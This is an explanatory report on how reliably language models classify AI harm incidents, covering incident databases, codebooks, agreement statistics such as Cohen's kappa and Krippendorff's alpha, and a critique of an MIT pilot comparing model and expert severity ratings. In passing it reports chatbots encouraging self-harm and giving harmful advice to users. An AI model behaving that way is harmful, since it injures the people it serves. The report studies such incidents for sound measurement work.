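# How reliably language models classify the harms caused by language models

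## What coding a harm involves and how agreement is measured

Coding is a research method for turning texts into data. A coder reads each text and assigns it to categories using a codebook, a set of written rules with definitions and examples. Political scientists code newspaper stories about protests this way, and aviation agencies code pilots' accounts of near-collisions.

Since the late 2010s, several organisations have coded harms that involve artificial intelligence, such as those caused by a car that failed to recognise a pedestrian, a welfare algorithm that accused families of fraud, and a chatbot that gave dangerous advice. People did much of the early coding. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a good deal of the work, mainly because reports arrive faster than people can read them. A language model in this role is called a model coder.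 Some of the harms it codes were caused by language models, sometimes by the same model that is coding them. To judge how well a model coder performs, readers need to know what decisions a coder makes and how researchers compare one coder's decisions with another's.

### One report through a codebook

Suppose a local newspaper prints this story, which is invented:

> A housing association runs a chatbot for its tenants. In March a tenant asked it whether she could stop paying rent until the association repaired her boiler. The chatbot replied that she could. She withheld two months' rent. The association charged her £180 in late fees and sent her an eviction notice, which it later withdrew. A spokesman said the chatbot had relied on an out-of-date policy.

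The coder first asks whether this is an AI harm at all. A widely used test comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, require four elements, all of which must be present:

1. an entity (a person, place or thing) that experiences the harm;
2. a harm event, where harm definitely occurred, or a harm issue, where it did not but reasonably could have;
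3. a direct link between that harm and a consequence of the AI system's behaviour;
4. an AI system.

The tenant is the entity and the late fees are a harm event. The link requires that the harm would not have happened if the AI system had been absent or had behaved differently, though the AI need not be the only cause. Hoffmann and Frase illustrate this with two crashes. A driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 because staff had not engaged the brakes after a maintenance check, so the crash was not an AI harm, even though AI ran the train. The self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians, so that crash was an AI harm. The tenant's case looks like the Uber crash, provided she would have paid her rent if the chatbot had answered correctly, which the story implies but does not quite establish.

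The fourth element can be hard to code. The newspaper does not report whether the chatbot was a language model or a menu of scripted answers, and the CSET framework deliberately leaves the definition of AI to whoever adapts it. A coder whose codebook covers rule-based software would include the case either way, but one whose codebook covers only generative models would have to guess.

The next thing to code is the type of harm. Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible harm, which an outsider could observe and verify (an injury, lost money, a wrecked car), from intangible harm, which an outsider generally cannot (psychological harm, discrimination, a loss of privacy). The £180 is a financial loss, so it is tangible. The tenant may also have spent some frightening weeks after the eviction notice, and codebooks differ on whether that distress can be coded. The version of the CSET framework written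 for the AI Incident Database has no code for it, because it records only three intangible harms: detrimental content, differential treatment of a protected group, and violations of rights or democratic norms. The scale in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, which grew out of CSET's categories, now has a separate entry for psychological harm, so her distress could be coded there.

The third decision is how severe the harm was. CSET left severity for future work, but the MIT scale covers it, with five levels from negligible to catastrophic for each of 13 types of harm. A coder would presumably put a £180 loss near the bottom of the financial scale. The eviction notice is harder to code. CSET's codebook for the database has a category for near misses, in which tangible harm would have occurred if not for randomness, luck or an atypical intervention. Two careful coders could disagree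 about whether the withdrawal of the notice was an atypical intervention or the ordinary result of a complaint.

The coder also has to judge intent and cause. Under the MIT project's causal scheme, described in Mylius (2025), *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the coder records which entity was responsible (human, AI or other), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Nobody seems to have meant to mislead the tenant, so "unintentional" is an easy choice. The entity is harder to choose. The chatbot gave the bad answer, but somebody at the association apparently failed to replace an old document, and the only evidence for that comes from the association's own spokesman. Judging what or who caused the harm is called attribution.

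### Reports and transcripts

The tenant's story is an incident report, a text that describes an event after it happened. The newspaper story includes the consequences and a one-line paraphrase of the chatbot's advice. Model coders also read conversation transcripts, which record what a user and a chatbot wrote to each other. A transcript of the tenant's chat would contain the exact wording of the bad advice, any doubts she raised, and whether the chatbot told her to check with a lawyer. It would include the late fees only if she came back later and mentioned them.

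This changes what a coder can sensibly record. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually a product error, not an incident, because an incident requires some concrete harm. A coder who has only the transcript often cannot apply that rule, and instead judges how dangerous the reply was or how distressed the user seemed. Figures from the two kinds of material therefore measure different things, even where the category names match.

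### Who does the coding

Four public records supply most of the examples in this field, and they divide the work between people and models quite differently.

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on people at almost every step. Anyone may submit a report. Human editors then decide whether it describes a specific event, whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and whether it goes beyond ordinary inconvenience. They also write the title and description and name the developer, the deployer and the harmed parties. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, allow AI-assisted editing but require an editor to open the source behind any citation, quotation, date or link that an AI tool produced, and to re-read the finished entry against the main source.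 By mid-November 2026, the database's incident numbers had reached 1828.

CSET's staff have added harm codes to part of this record. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two annotators classify each incident independently, their annotations go through peer review, and a random selection gets a further quality check before publication. The process is slow, and in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted 214 incidents with these codes when the database held more than 750.

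The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes its cases from people. It began in June 2019 as a private professional project, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* catalogue entry, and has since become an open, crowdsourced resource. Researchers often code its cases themselves. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), for example, derives a classification of causes and responsible parties from 202 of the repository's privacy and ethics cases.

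By contrast, language models carry out nearly the whole process for the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, and the monitor retrieves those with AI-related tags. A small model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that look unrelated. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles under each event, and if most of the articles receive a different label, the event takes that label. A third model, o3-mini, reads three articles from different outlets and writes the title, the summary, the harm type, the severity and the affected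 groups. A numerical comparison of summaries then picks out the ten closest existing events, and o3-mini decides whether the new event duplicates any of them. People wrote the definitions, but none of the published steps involves a person reading individual cases. In August 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* displayed about 17,100 incidents and hazards, each with a model-written reason for its label.

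The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a model to code cases that people have chosen and edited for the AIID. In the 2025 version that Mylius describes, the tool sent each incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice. The first call summarised the reports, listed the harms and assigned the risk categories. The second rated severity from the structured list of harms alone, without the commentary in the original articles, which had contributed to misclassifications. The tool also stored a short justification for every decision so that someone could later work out why a code was wrong. A company called Arcola AI now runs the pipeline, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the tracker's coverage at 1,600 incidents.

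Each record has its own codebook, so one can list an event as a harm that another correctly leaves out. In August 2026 the OECD monitor listed as an incident the exposure of 9 million facial images by ClarityCheck, a face-search service that had left a cloud database unsecured. The monitor counted the misconfigured storage as a malfunction of the AI system. The AIID guide excludes a very similar case, in which a company's AI programme leaks data through conventional access controls and no AI component causes the leak. The monitor also lists a fall in youth employment in South Korea, on the ground that AI led to it indirectly. The OECD definition covers harms to which AI leads "directly or indirectly", whereas CSET requires a direct link and the MIT severity scale leaves out diffuse harms such as labour displacement. In 2023 Hoffmann and Frase noted that the AIID and AIAAIC both showed a steep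 rise in incidents but differed substantially in their absolute numbers, probably because they used different definitions and collected cases differently.

Other publications draw on the codes from these websites. The tracker's output has informed accounts of incident trends in the 2026 World Disasters Report and in Time magazine, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). The OECD's analysts used their own monitor for *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which sorts the coverage into 14 themes, and CSET's researchers have used AIID records to study how AI harms come about. Most readers of such work see a bar chart but not the individual judgements behind it, or the choices newspapers and editors made about which events to record.

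### Measuring agreement

The simplest comparison between two coders is percentage agreement, also called exact match. It is the number of items to which both gave the same code, divided by the total number of items. It can greatly overstate how reliable the coders are when one category is rare.

Say two coders each read 100 reports and mark the severe ones. Each marks 10, and they have 5 of those in common.

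| | Coder B: severe | Coder B: not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: severe** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Coder A: not severe** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The coders agree on 90 of the 100 reports, calling 5 severe and 85 not severe. Most of that 90% agreement comes from ordinary cases, which are easy to agree on. The severe cases presumably matter most, yet the coders disagree on 10 of the 15 reports that at least one of them called severe.

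The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement pₑ that two coders would reach by chance if each handed out codes at random in their usual proportions:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Multiplying the two coders' shares for each category and adding the products gives pₑ. Both would say "severe" by chance 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, and "not severe" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so pₑ = 0.82. Then κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

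A coder can reach high raw agreement without reading the reports, which is why the correction is needed. If someone marks all 100 reports "not severe", they agree with Coder A on 90 of them, as Coder B does. But chance agreement is then 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is zero.

Kappa depends on how common the categories are. If each coder had marked 50 of the 100 reports as severe, and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. So a kappa from a sample where severe cases are common is not directly comparable with one from a sample where they are rare. The usual verbal labels (0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial") are conventions that don't account for this or for how serious the consequences of errors would be.

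For severity, plain kappa has a further defect. It treats a confusion of "negligible" with "catastrophic" as no worse than a confusion of two neighbouring levels. Quadratic weighted kappa charges each disagreement by the square of its distance. On a scale with k levels, if one coder chose level i and the other level j, the cost is

wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

With five levels the denominator is 4² = 16. A miss by one level costs 1/16, a miss by two costs 4/16, a miss by three costs 9/16, and a miss across the whole scale costs 1. Nine one-level misses therefore weigh as much as a single three-level miss. The coefficient compares the total cost actually observed with the total expected by chance:

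κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ)

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of items that the first coder put at level i and the second at level j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, again the product of the two coders' proportions. If every disagreement had a weight of 1, the formula would reduce to ordinary kappa.

Quadratic weighting reduces the effect of small disagreements only when the ratings spread over enough of the scale for larger ones to be likely. Suppose the two coders in the table had used a five-level scale, but all their ratings fell on the lowest two levels. Every disagreement, whether observed or expected by chance, would get a weight of 1/16. The weights would cancel in the formula's division, and the result would again be 0.44.

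Cohen's coefficients handle two coders at a time. Krippendorff's alpha, which the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff developed for content analysis, works for any number of coders, tolerates missing codes, and accepts different measures of distance. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between codes that different coders gave the same item. Dₑ is the average distance between any two codes in the whole pool, regardless of coder or item. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For ratings treated as evenly spaced, it is the squared difference. In the table, the coders disagree on 10 of 100 reports, so Dₒ = 0.10. The pool has 200 codes, 20 "severe" and 180 "not severe", so the probability that a random pair differs is Dₑ = 2 × 20 × 180 / (200 × 199), or about 0.181. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10 / 0.181, or about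 0.45, slightly above kappa. Alpha and kappa are usually close when there are two coders and no missing data.

All of these measures treat the coders as equals. When one set of codes serves as the reference, as it does when researchers test a model against experts, two further quantities show which way the errors run. For a category such as "severe":

precision = reports correctly marked severe / all reports the model marked severe

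recall = reports correctly marked severe / all reports that are severe in the reference

If Coder A is the reference, Coder B has a precision of 50% and a recall of 50%. Suppose a model marks 20 reports as severe, including 8 of A's 10. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 40%. It agrees with A on 86 reports, and its kappa is 0.46, close to B's. But the model marks twice as many reports as severe as A does, while B marks the same number as A. A single agreement figure doesn't show this difference, which is a good reason to report precision and recall for any category that will appear in a headline.

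### What experts' agreement can establish

Whether a kappa of 0.44 is bad depends on how well people do at the same task. The human baseline is the agreement between human coders who worked independently, before any discussion. It can be low. In the MIT tracker's pilot study, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research reached a weighted kappa of 0.31 on severity. Paeth and colleagues report that repeated work on the CSET definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators but didn't remove it, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience to the work.

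After the independent round, the coders usually discuss their disagreements and settle on one label per item, or take a majority vote if there are enough coders. This consensus label becomes the reference for testing a model. In the MIT pilot, two people coded separately, their agreement set the baseline, and the labels they settled on afterwards became the benchmark.

A model that "exceeds the human baseline" in such a design may be no more accurate than the experts. The baseline is how often one expert agrees with another, while the model's score is how often it agrees with a consensus, which should contain fewer errors than either expert's own answers. Suppose two experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If discussion then yields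 a consensus that is right 90% of the time, a model with the same 80% accuracy and equally independent errors will match it 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, six points above the baseline. A fairer comparison would score the model and a third expert, who took no part in the consensus, against the same consensus labels.

Agreement doesn't prove that a code is correct, although disagreement proves that at least one coder is wrong when the question has one correct answer. In the tenant's case, suppose the spokesman's account was false, and the chatbot made up its answer because the association had never given it a policy document. Two experts and a model reading the same article would all code the cause as an out-of-date policy, so they would reach a kappa of 1 and all be wrong. Consistency between runs is even weaker evidence, because a model that gives the same code three times may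 be repeating the same mistake.

The AIID records publicly documented allegations and does not rule on every factual claim, so a code attached to one of its entries is an interpretation of what somebody alleged. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to an editor, such as how a company had configured its system, from facts that nobody can recover, such as the contents of destroyed logs. They put causation in the second group because it depends on what would have happened if the AI had behaved differently. Companies could fill some of the gaps, but *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) points out that they have little incentive to do so without reporting rules. The reviewers in the MIT pilot were told to use only the raw reports and no outside knowledge. This is the right rule for a fair comparison between people and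 models, and it means the comparison measures how well each reads the reports.

Some codes have a better check, because a death, a fine or a broken arm leaves records outside the news story, and a court or regulator may later establish what a system did. Under the AIID guide, editors should revise or remove an entry when later reporting undermines its central premise, for example when the finding that a video was a deepfake is discredited. Intangible harms can seldom be checked this way. Hoffmann and Frase mention a Scottish football club whose AI-operated camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so that viewers missed the match. Some people would call that a disappointment, while others would say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress and therefore harm, and no document is likely to settle the question. In such cases a study can only report who the coders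 were and how far they differed, because a different group could reasonably have reached a different consensus.

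## Rating the type and severity of harm in incident reports

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates severity in more detail than the other public records do, and its team has compared models' ratings with people's. In June 2026 the team reported that the best model agreed with experts at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. The result is encouraging, but it comes from ten incidents and depends heavily on which ratings the team compared.

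### How the MIT scale works

Mylius based the first version of the scale on CSET's categories of harm. It covered ten types, five tangible and five intangible. The tangible harms were injury or death, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The intangible harms were toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment of different groups, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and loss of privacy. The tracker added criteria for rating the severity of each type, and made them quantifiable where possible.

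Scores originally ran from 0 to 10. According to a note from the AI Incident Tracker (2025), the team cut the scale to five points in June 2025, tried to remove ambiguities from the definitions, and reran the model on the whole database so that old and new ratings would be consistent. The model also began to list ambiguities and alternative interpretations for each incident, to show people what might be worth rechecking.

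The MIT AI Risk Initiative still used ten types of harm in mid-June 2026. By November it had 13, after adding psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

Each type of harm gets three ratings, which Giudici, Sarabia and Vei describe as direct, indirect and inferred in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026). For the tenant who got bad legal advice, the late fees would be a direct financial harm, and a bank later refusing her a loan because of the arrears would be an indirect one. An inferred harm is one that the model deduces from the description. The paper used the tracker's export of 10 June 2026, which held 44,940 severity ratings, three for each of ten types of harm in 1,498 incidents.

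The MIT AI Risk Initiative explains that the lowest severity level, "Negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated. The levels have meaning only within a type of harm. Mylius does not claim that a given level of privacy harm is as bad as the same level of physical harm.

Before the pilot, the only evidence of accuracy came from spot checks. In April 2025 Mylius estimated that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from the one a human reader would give. These differences were more common for qualitative types of harm, where the rating depends on how a reader interprets the wording, than for quantitative ones. They were fairly small because the scale then had 11 points. On the current scale, two points is half the distance from negligible to catastrophic, so the 20% estimate can't be applied to it.

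### The June 2026 pilot

For the pilot, the MIT AI Risk Initiative chose ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. Seven were chosen to represent MIT's seven domains of AI risk, such as misinformation or privacy and security, with one incident for each. The other three came from the most common domains: discrimination and toxicity, malicious actors, and AI system failures. Two reviewers separately coded every incident, using the instructions given to the models, and then agreed on final labels.

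Eight models coded the same incidents. Four were versions of Anthropic's Claude: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4 (which the tracker was already using), Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The others were OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The team measured agreement by weighted kappa for ordered categories and by the percentage of exact matches for the rest.

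| Taxonomy | Ratings | Measure | Models against the consensus, original instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 | Weighted kappa (reviewers: 0.31) | Several at or above the reviewers' figure; Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 furthest above |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Weighted kappa (reviewers: 0.56) | Four of the eight below zero |
| Causal categories | 30 | Exact match | All eight comfortably above the reviewers |
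| Risk domain (7 options) | 10 | Exact match | Most close to the reviewers; Gemini 3 Flash Preview clearly above |
| Risk subdomain (24 options) | 10 | Exact match | Some about one incident below the reviewers |

The causal categories were the easiest for the models, which may be partly because one of the three causal questions is whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that, in the full database, no more than a few percent of incidents in any year are classed as pre-deployment. A coder who always answered "after" would seldom be wrong, although this would help the reviewers as much as the models.

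Risk level was the hardest to classify. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four risk tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The tier depends on the use and may have little to do with how much harm occurred. A tenants' chatbot would probably be in the limited tier however much harm its advice did. Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B all scored below zero, which is worse than chance. With only ten incidents, bad luck could partly explain those scores. But the models come from three different companies, and clearer instructions helped, so they had probably misread the tier definitions in similar ways.

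To fix this, the team asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the reasoning behind the models' risk-level ratings, especially those that differed from the consensus, and to propose five clarifications. The team tested each one separately and then all five together. Opus 4.6 with the combined clarifications did best overall and matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five taxonomies.

Across all combinations of model and instructions, 43% of the incorrect risk-level ratings were too high and 57% were too low. The MIT AI Risk Initiative interprets this as no strong bias in either direction. That seems right for the pooled errors, but pooling could hide opposite biases in different models. The pilot also reports this split only for risk level, not for severity, where a consistent bias would matter more to readers of harm statistics.

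The team also ran each model three times on every incident. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, giving the same answer 94% of the time on average across the taxonomies, and Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69%. Haiku was also one of the three models that did best on severity, so some of its good score may have come from a lucky run. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) dealt with this variation by having a model classify each incident three times and keeping the categories that appeared at least twice. This removes most one-off errors, but not misreadings that recur on every run.

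### Whether the models matched the experts

The MIT AI Risk Initiative concludes that model classification has "comparable accuracy to the human baseline", but the pilot can't really establish this.

The pilot measured the models' agreement with the consensus, but its human baseline was the reviewers' agreement with each other. Agreeing with a consensus is usually easier than agreeing with another reviewer, so a model could beat the human baseline and still match the consensus less often than either reviewer did.

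Two related studies avoided the problem by treating the model as one more coder. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) had a model and two people use the same instructions to label 300 records of how organisations responded to AI incidents. The model agreed with each person more than the two people agreed with each other. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with the tracker, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on two questions, one about injuries and damage involving autonomous vehicles and the other about chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. For each incident, coders decided whether the subject and the harm event each fitted the question, and so whether the incident was a full match. Three people coded the vehicle incidents and four coded the chatbot incidents.

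| Question | Decision | Mean kappa, model with people | Mean kappa, people with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | Full match | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| | Subject | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| | Harm event | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Chatbots and self-harm | Full match | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| | Subject | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| | Harm event | 0.83 | 0.87 |

By this measure, the model did better than the people on the full match. On the harm event, the part closest to this report's subject, it did much worse than they did for vehicles and slightly worse for chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check because it used one model, one run and a few coders. They also suspect that the model's labels may have leaked to one person, who agreed perfectly with the model on the chatbot matches. Still, both studies suggest that models can do about as well as people in a fairer comparison than the pilot's,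 at least when the question has a fairly definite answer.

The reviewers' kappa for severity was low, at 0.31, a level of agreement the MIT team itself describes as only "fair". A model can match it and still disagree with the consensus a good deal. The figure also pools ten types of harm. A deepfake scam will usually get the lowest rating for environmental damage and a higher one for financial loss, so much of a coder's agreement comes from recognising which types apply. The pooled kappa therefore gives little idea of how well a coder separates a 3 from a 4.

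The 100 severity ratings also carry less information than 100 independent ratings would, because a coder who misunderstands one incident may get several of its ten ratings wrong. The usual correction for clustered data divides the number of ratings by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings per incident and ρ is the correlation between errors within an incident. If ρ were 0.3, the 100 ratings would be worth about 100 / 3.7 ≈ 27 independent ones. For the taxonomies with one rating per incident, a model that gets seven of ten right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 93%, at 95% confidence.

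The team also developed and scored the revised instructions on the same ten incidents. Trying several versions and keeping the best tends to raise the score even if no version is better than the others. Suppose six versions each had a true accuracy of 60% and made their errors independently. Any one of them would have about a 17% chance of getting eight or more incidents right, but the best of the six would have about a 67% chance. Versions of the same instructions make many of the same errors, so the real effect would be smaller. The clarifications may well have helped, but measuring by how much would require new incidents.

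The pilot's ten incidents also don't resemble the database. In the export that Giudici and colleagues used, malicious actors accounted for 567 of the 1,498 incidents (38%), and socioeconomic and environmental harms for 24 (under 2%). The pilot had two incidents from the first domain and one from the second. An average over the sample therefore doesn't estimate accuracy over the whole database, though the selection was a sensible way to try out every domain.

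The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that its small numbers of incidents and reviewers are limitations. With only ten incidents, a single one moves an exact-match score by ten points, so the Initiative treats differences of one or two incidents as noise. It plans a larger study with more expert-reviewed incidents, some of which will not be used to revise the instructions, and will then reclassify the full database. It also suggests that models might score the relevance of every category instead of picking one.

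By late November 2026 the larger study had not appeared. The MIT AI Risk Initiative still listed an article on the validation as forthcoming and acknowledged on the tracker's home page that it had not completed a systematic validation study. The pilot did not cover the three types of harm added since June.

### Tests on the kind of harm and the response to it

Models have a better chance of classifying a report correctly when the codebook asks about something the text states outright. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, coded what people and companies did after an AI harm came to light. They defined ten kinds of reparative action, including public outcry, compensation, lawsuits and changes in the law, and used GPT-4 Turbo to look for them in 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository. They instructed the model not to infer anything. For each kind of action, it first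 decided whether the text explicitly mentioned it and, if so, named who initiated it and gave the evidence from the text.

Three people coded a test set of 200 cases, 20 for each kind of action. The model matched them on 87% of the actions and 79% of the stakeholders (the people or organisations that had acted). The coders agreed with each other on 93% of the actions and 90% of the stakeholders, though these figures are rough because each pair of coders had only five cases in common. The model therefore fell short of human agreement on a task that looks easier than rating severity.

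The model did best on lawsuits, penalties such as fines, and changes in law or policy, scoring 95% on each. It did worst on investigations, compensation and changes to an AI system's design, scoring 80% on each. Each category had 20 cases, so the gap is three cases. Although the model nearly always recognised a lawsuit, it scored only 67% on working out who had brought it, even with half credit for partly correct answers.

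Xiao and colleagues balanced the test set so that, for each action, half the cases included it and half did not. Chance agreement is then 50%, and the 87% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.74. But the study found compensation in only about 6% of real incidents, so the model's 80% on a balanced test gives little idea of how accurate that 6% figure is.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) shows that a model can be very unreliable on a rare category. It used a model to code passages about AI in companies' annual reports and checked the results against 474 passages labelled by a person. The person found no harm in any of the passages, but the model tagged 40 as describing harm. Annual reports are a special case, since companies use them largely to list what might go wrong, and a model that confuses possible harm with actual harm will make this mistake repeatedly. The model also agreed with the person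 much less on finer categories. The overlap between their labels (the labels both used, divided by the labels either used) was 0.73 for the broad type of mention and 0.33 for the ten types of risk.

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) used the same measure of overlap in an earlier experiment. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, they proposed a taxonomy for attacks on AI systems, and three of them applied it to five incidents. Their labels overlapped by 0.71 on average. ChatGPT's labels overlapped with those of human coders by around 0.55 on cases from the AI Incident Database, and the team concluded that models should only assist human annotators. The ChatGPT result is now mainly of historical interest, because models have changed so much since the paper first appeared in December 2024. The observation about the human coders is less dated. The three disagreed most on the fields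 for harm, where two of them had much less background than the third, and Bieringer and colleagues took this as a sign that coders need guidelines.

Experienced teams also find some of these judgements harder than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 hand-coded incidents involving children and reports how well the coders agreed on 150 of them before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm. Kappa was 0.58 for whether an incident carried a credible worst-case risk, which is closer to a judgement of severity. The two coefficients aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect lower agreement on the second judgement.

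### Why severity is hard to rate

Missing information is the most basic difficulty in rating harm from incident reports. A story about a voice-cloning scam may omit how much the victims lost, perhaps because the journalist didn't know. Paeth and colleagues regard uncertainty about the cause, extent and severity of harm as unavoidable in incident reporting. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, even human coders couldn't assign what the study terms an internal harm category to 112 incidents (8.4%), because there wasn't enough detail.

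A codebook can include a label for incidents whose severity is unclear. An early set of CSET annotations, summarised on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, had one overall severity field, and annotators marked 16 of 99 incidents "unclear/unknown". On the current MIT scale, incidents whose reports mention no financial loss fall under "negligible", along with those that have a confirmed loss of a few pounds. The "negligible" category therefore presumably includes some incidents with large but unreported losses.

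Because the AI Incident Database records allegations, coders also have to decide how to rate unconfirmed harm. When a family sues a chatbot company over a suicide, the death is certain but the chatbot's role in it is disputed. One coder might give the highest rating for physical harm because somebody died, while another might withhold that rating until a court has ruled. Both choices are defensible, so unless the codebook has a rule for such cases, two careful coders who interpret the facts the same way can give ratings several levels apart.

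A single entry can contain several harms, or thousands. The MIT scale rates each type of harm separately but doesn't separate the people affected, so one financial rating has to cover both a person who lost her savings and a thousand others who lost a few pounds each. *AI Harmonics* (2025), which proposes a way of ranking AI risks by severity, points out that the tracker rates types of harm without specifying which groups suffered them, whereas the AIAAIC data include both.

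Some entries don't describe a single event. Mengesha and colleagues used a model to search the AI Incident Database for 2025 cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, and it found 12 full matches. Six concerned individuals, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite stories about a general problem. The model estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all of them from two of the composites. For 2024, it found two matches and counted two harms. A single severity rating isn't sensible for an entry that might represent one death or a hundred thousand worrying conversations.

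The ratings also cluster at the bottom of the scale. For direct financial harm, Giudici and colleagues found that 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents (78%) had a rating of 1, and only 10 had a rating of 5. Ratings for environmental damage are even more concentrated there. An earlier version of the tracker's dashboard, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, showed only one incident with a direct environmental rating above negligible.

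The low ratings have two plausible explanations. One is that most AI incidents probably cause no direct financial loss or environmental damage, in which case the ratings are correct. Human coders' ratings also cluster at the low end. In the early CSET annotations, they rated 46 of the 99 incidents "negligible", 19 "minor", 12 "moderate" and 6 "severe". The other explanation is what the MIT AI Risk Initiative calls score-range bias, a tendency of language models to use only a narrow band of a scale. A distribution of ratings can't show how much each explanation contributes. Finding out would require comparing the model's ratings with people's on incidents where the harm clearly occurred, to see whether the model's ratings cover a narrower range.

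Bunched ratings inflate raw agreement. For example, a coder who gave every incident a 1 for direct financial harm would match 78% of the tracker's ratings.

### How much an exact score means

Giudici and colleagues argue that precise numerical severity scores for AI harms are often unavailable or unreliable, because sources assign them inconsistently and annotators work from incomplete information. They treat the tracker's ratings only as a ranking, in which a 4 is worse than a 3 but the step from 3 to 4 is not necessarily equal to the step from 1 to 2.

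Three incidents rated 1, 1 and 5 have the same mean severity as three rated 2, 2 and 3, but the first group includes a catastrophe and the second includes nothing worse than a moderate harm. Comparing mean severity between two years or two companies assumes that the levels are evenly spaced, which the scale was not designed to ensure.

Using only the order of the severity levels still leaves difficulties, because the paper's ranking of harms changes with the rating and the measure used. On its measure of how high the ratings go on the scale, malicious content ranks worst for direct harm, but financial loss ranks worst for inferred harm. Giudici and colleagues also measure how unevenly the incidents are spread over the five levels when all three ratings are taken together. Environmental harm ranks first on this second measure, and malicious content ranks last.

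Environmental harm ranks first because almost all its ratings are at one level, evidently the lowest. It scores 0.461, and by the paper's formula a type of harm for which every incident had the same rating would score about 0.462. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't indicate greater severity, but they also suggest that the top-ranked types may warrant closer examination when people set priorities. This index gives no reason to examine environmental harm more closely.

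Comparisons between types of harm have a related weakness. The tracker's timeline, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes, lets users sort incidents by their highest rating in any category. This helps users find serious cases to read, but it also puts a "severe" privacy harm and a "severe" physical injury in the same bar of the chart, though Mylius never claimed that the two were equivalent.

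Severity ratings can still be useful, especially when the criteria refer to things that can be counted. A report of three deaths leaves much less room for interpretation than a report of damage to public trust, and the spot checks in 2025 found fewer discrepancies where the criteria were quantitative. A list of incidents in which somebody reportedly died is therefore much more reliable than a claim that harm to democratic norms rose from 2.1 to 2.4.

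## Coding cause, intent and responsibility

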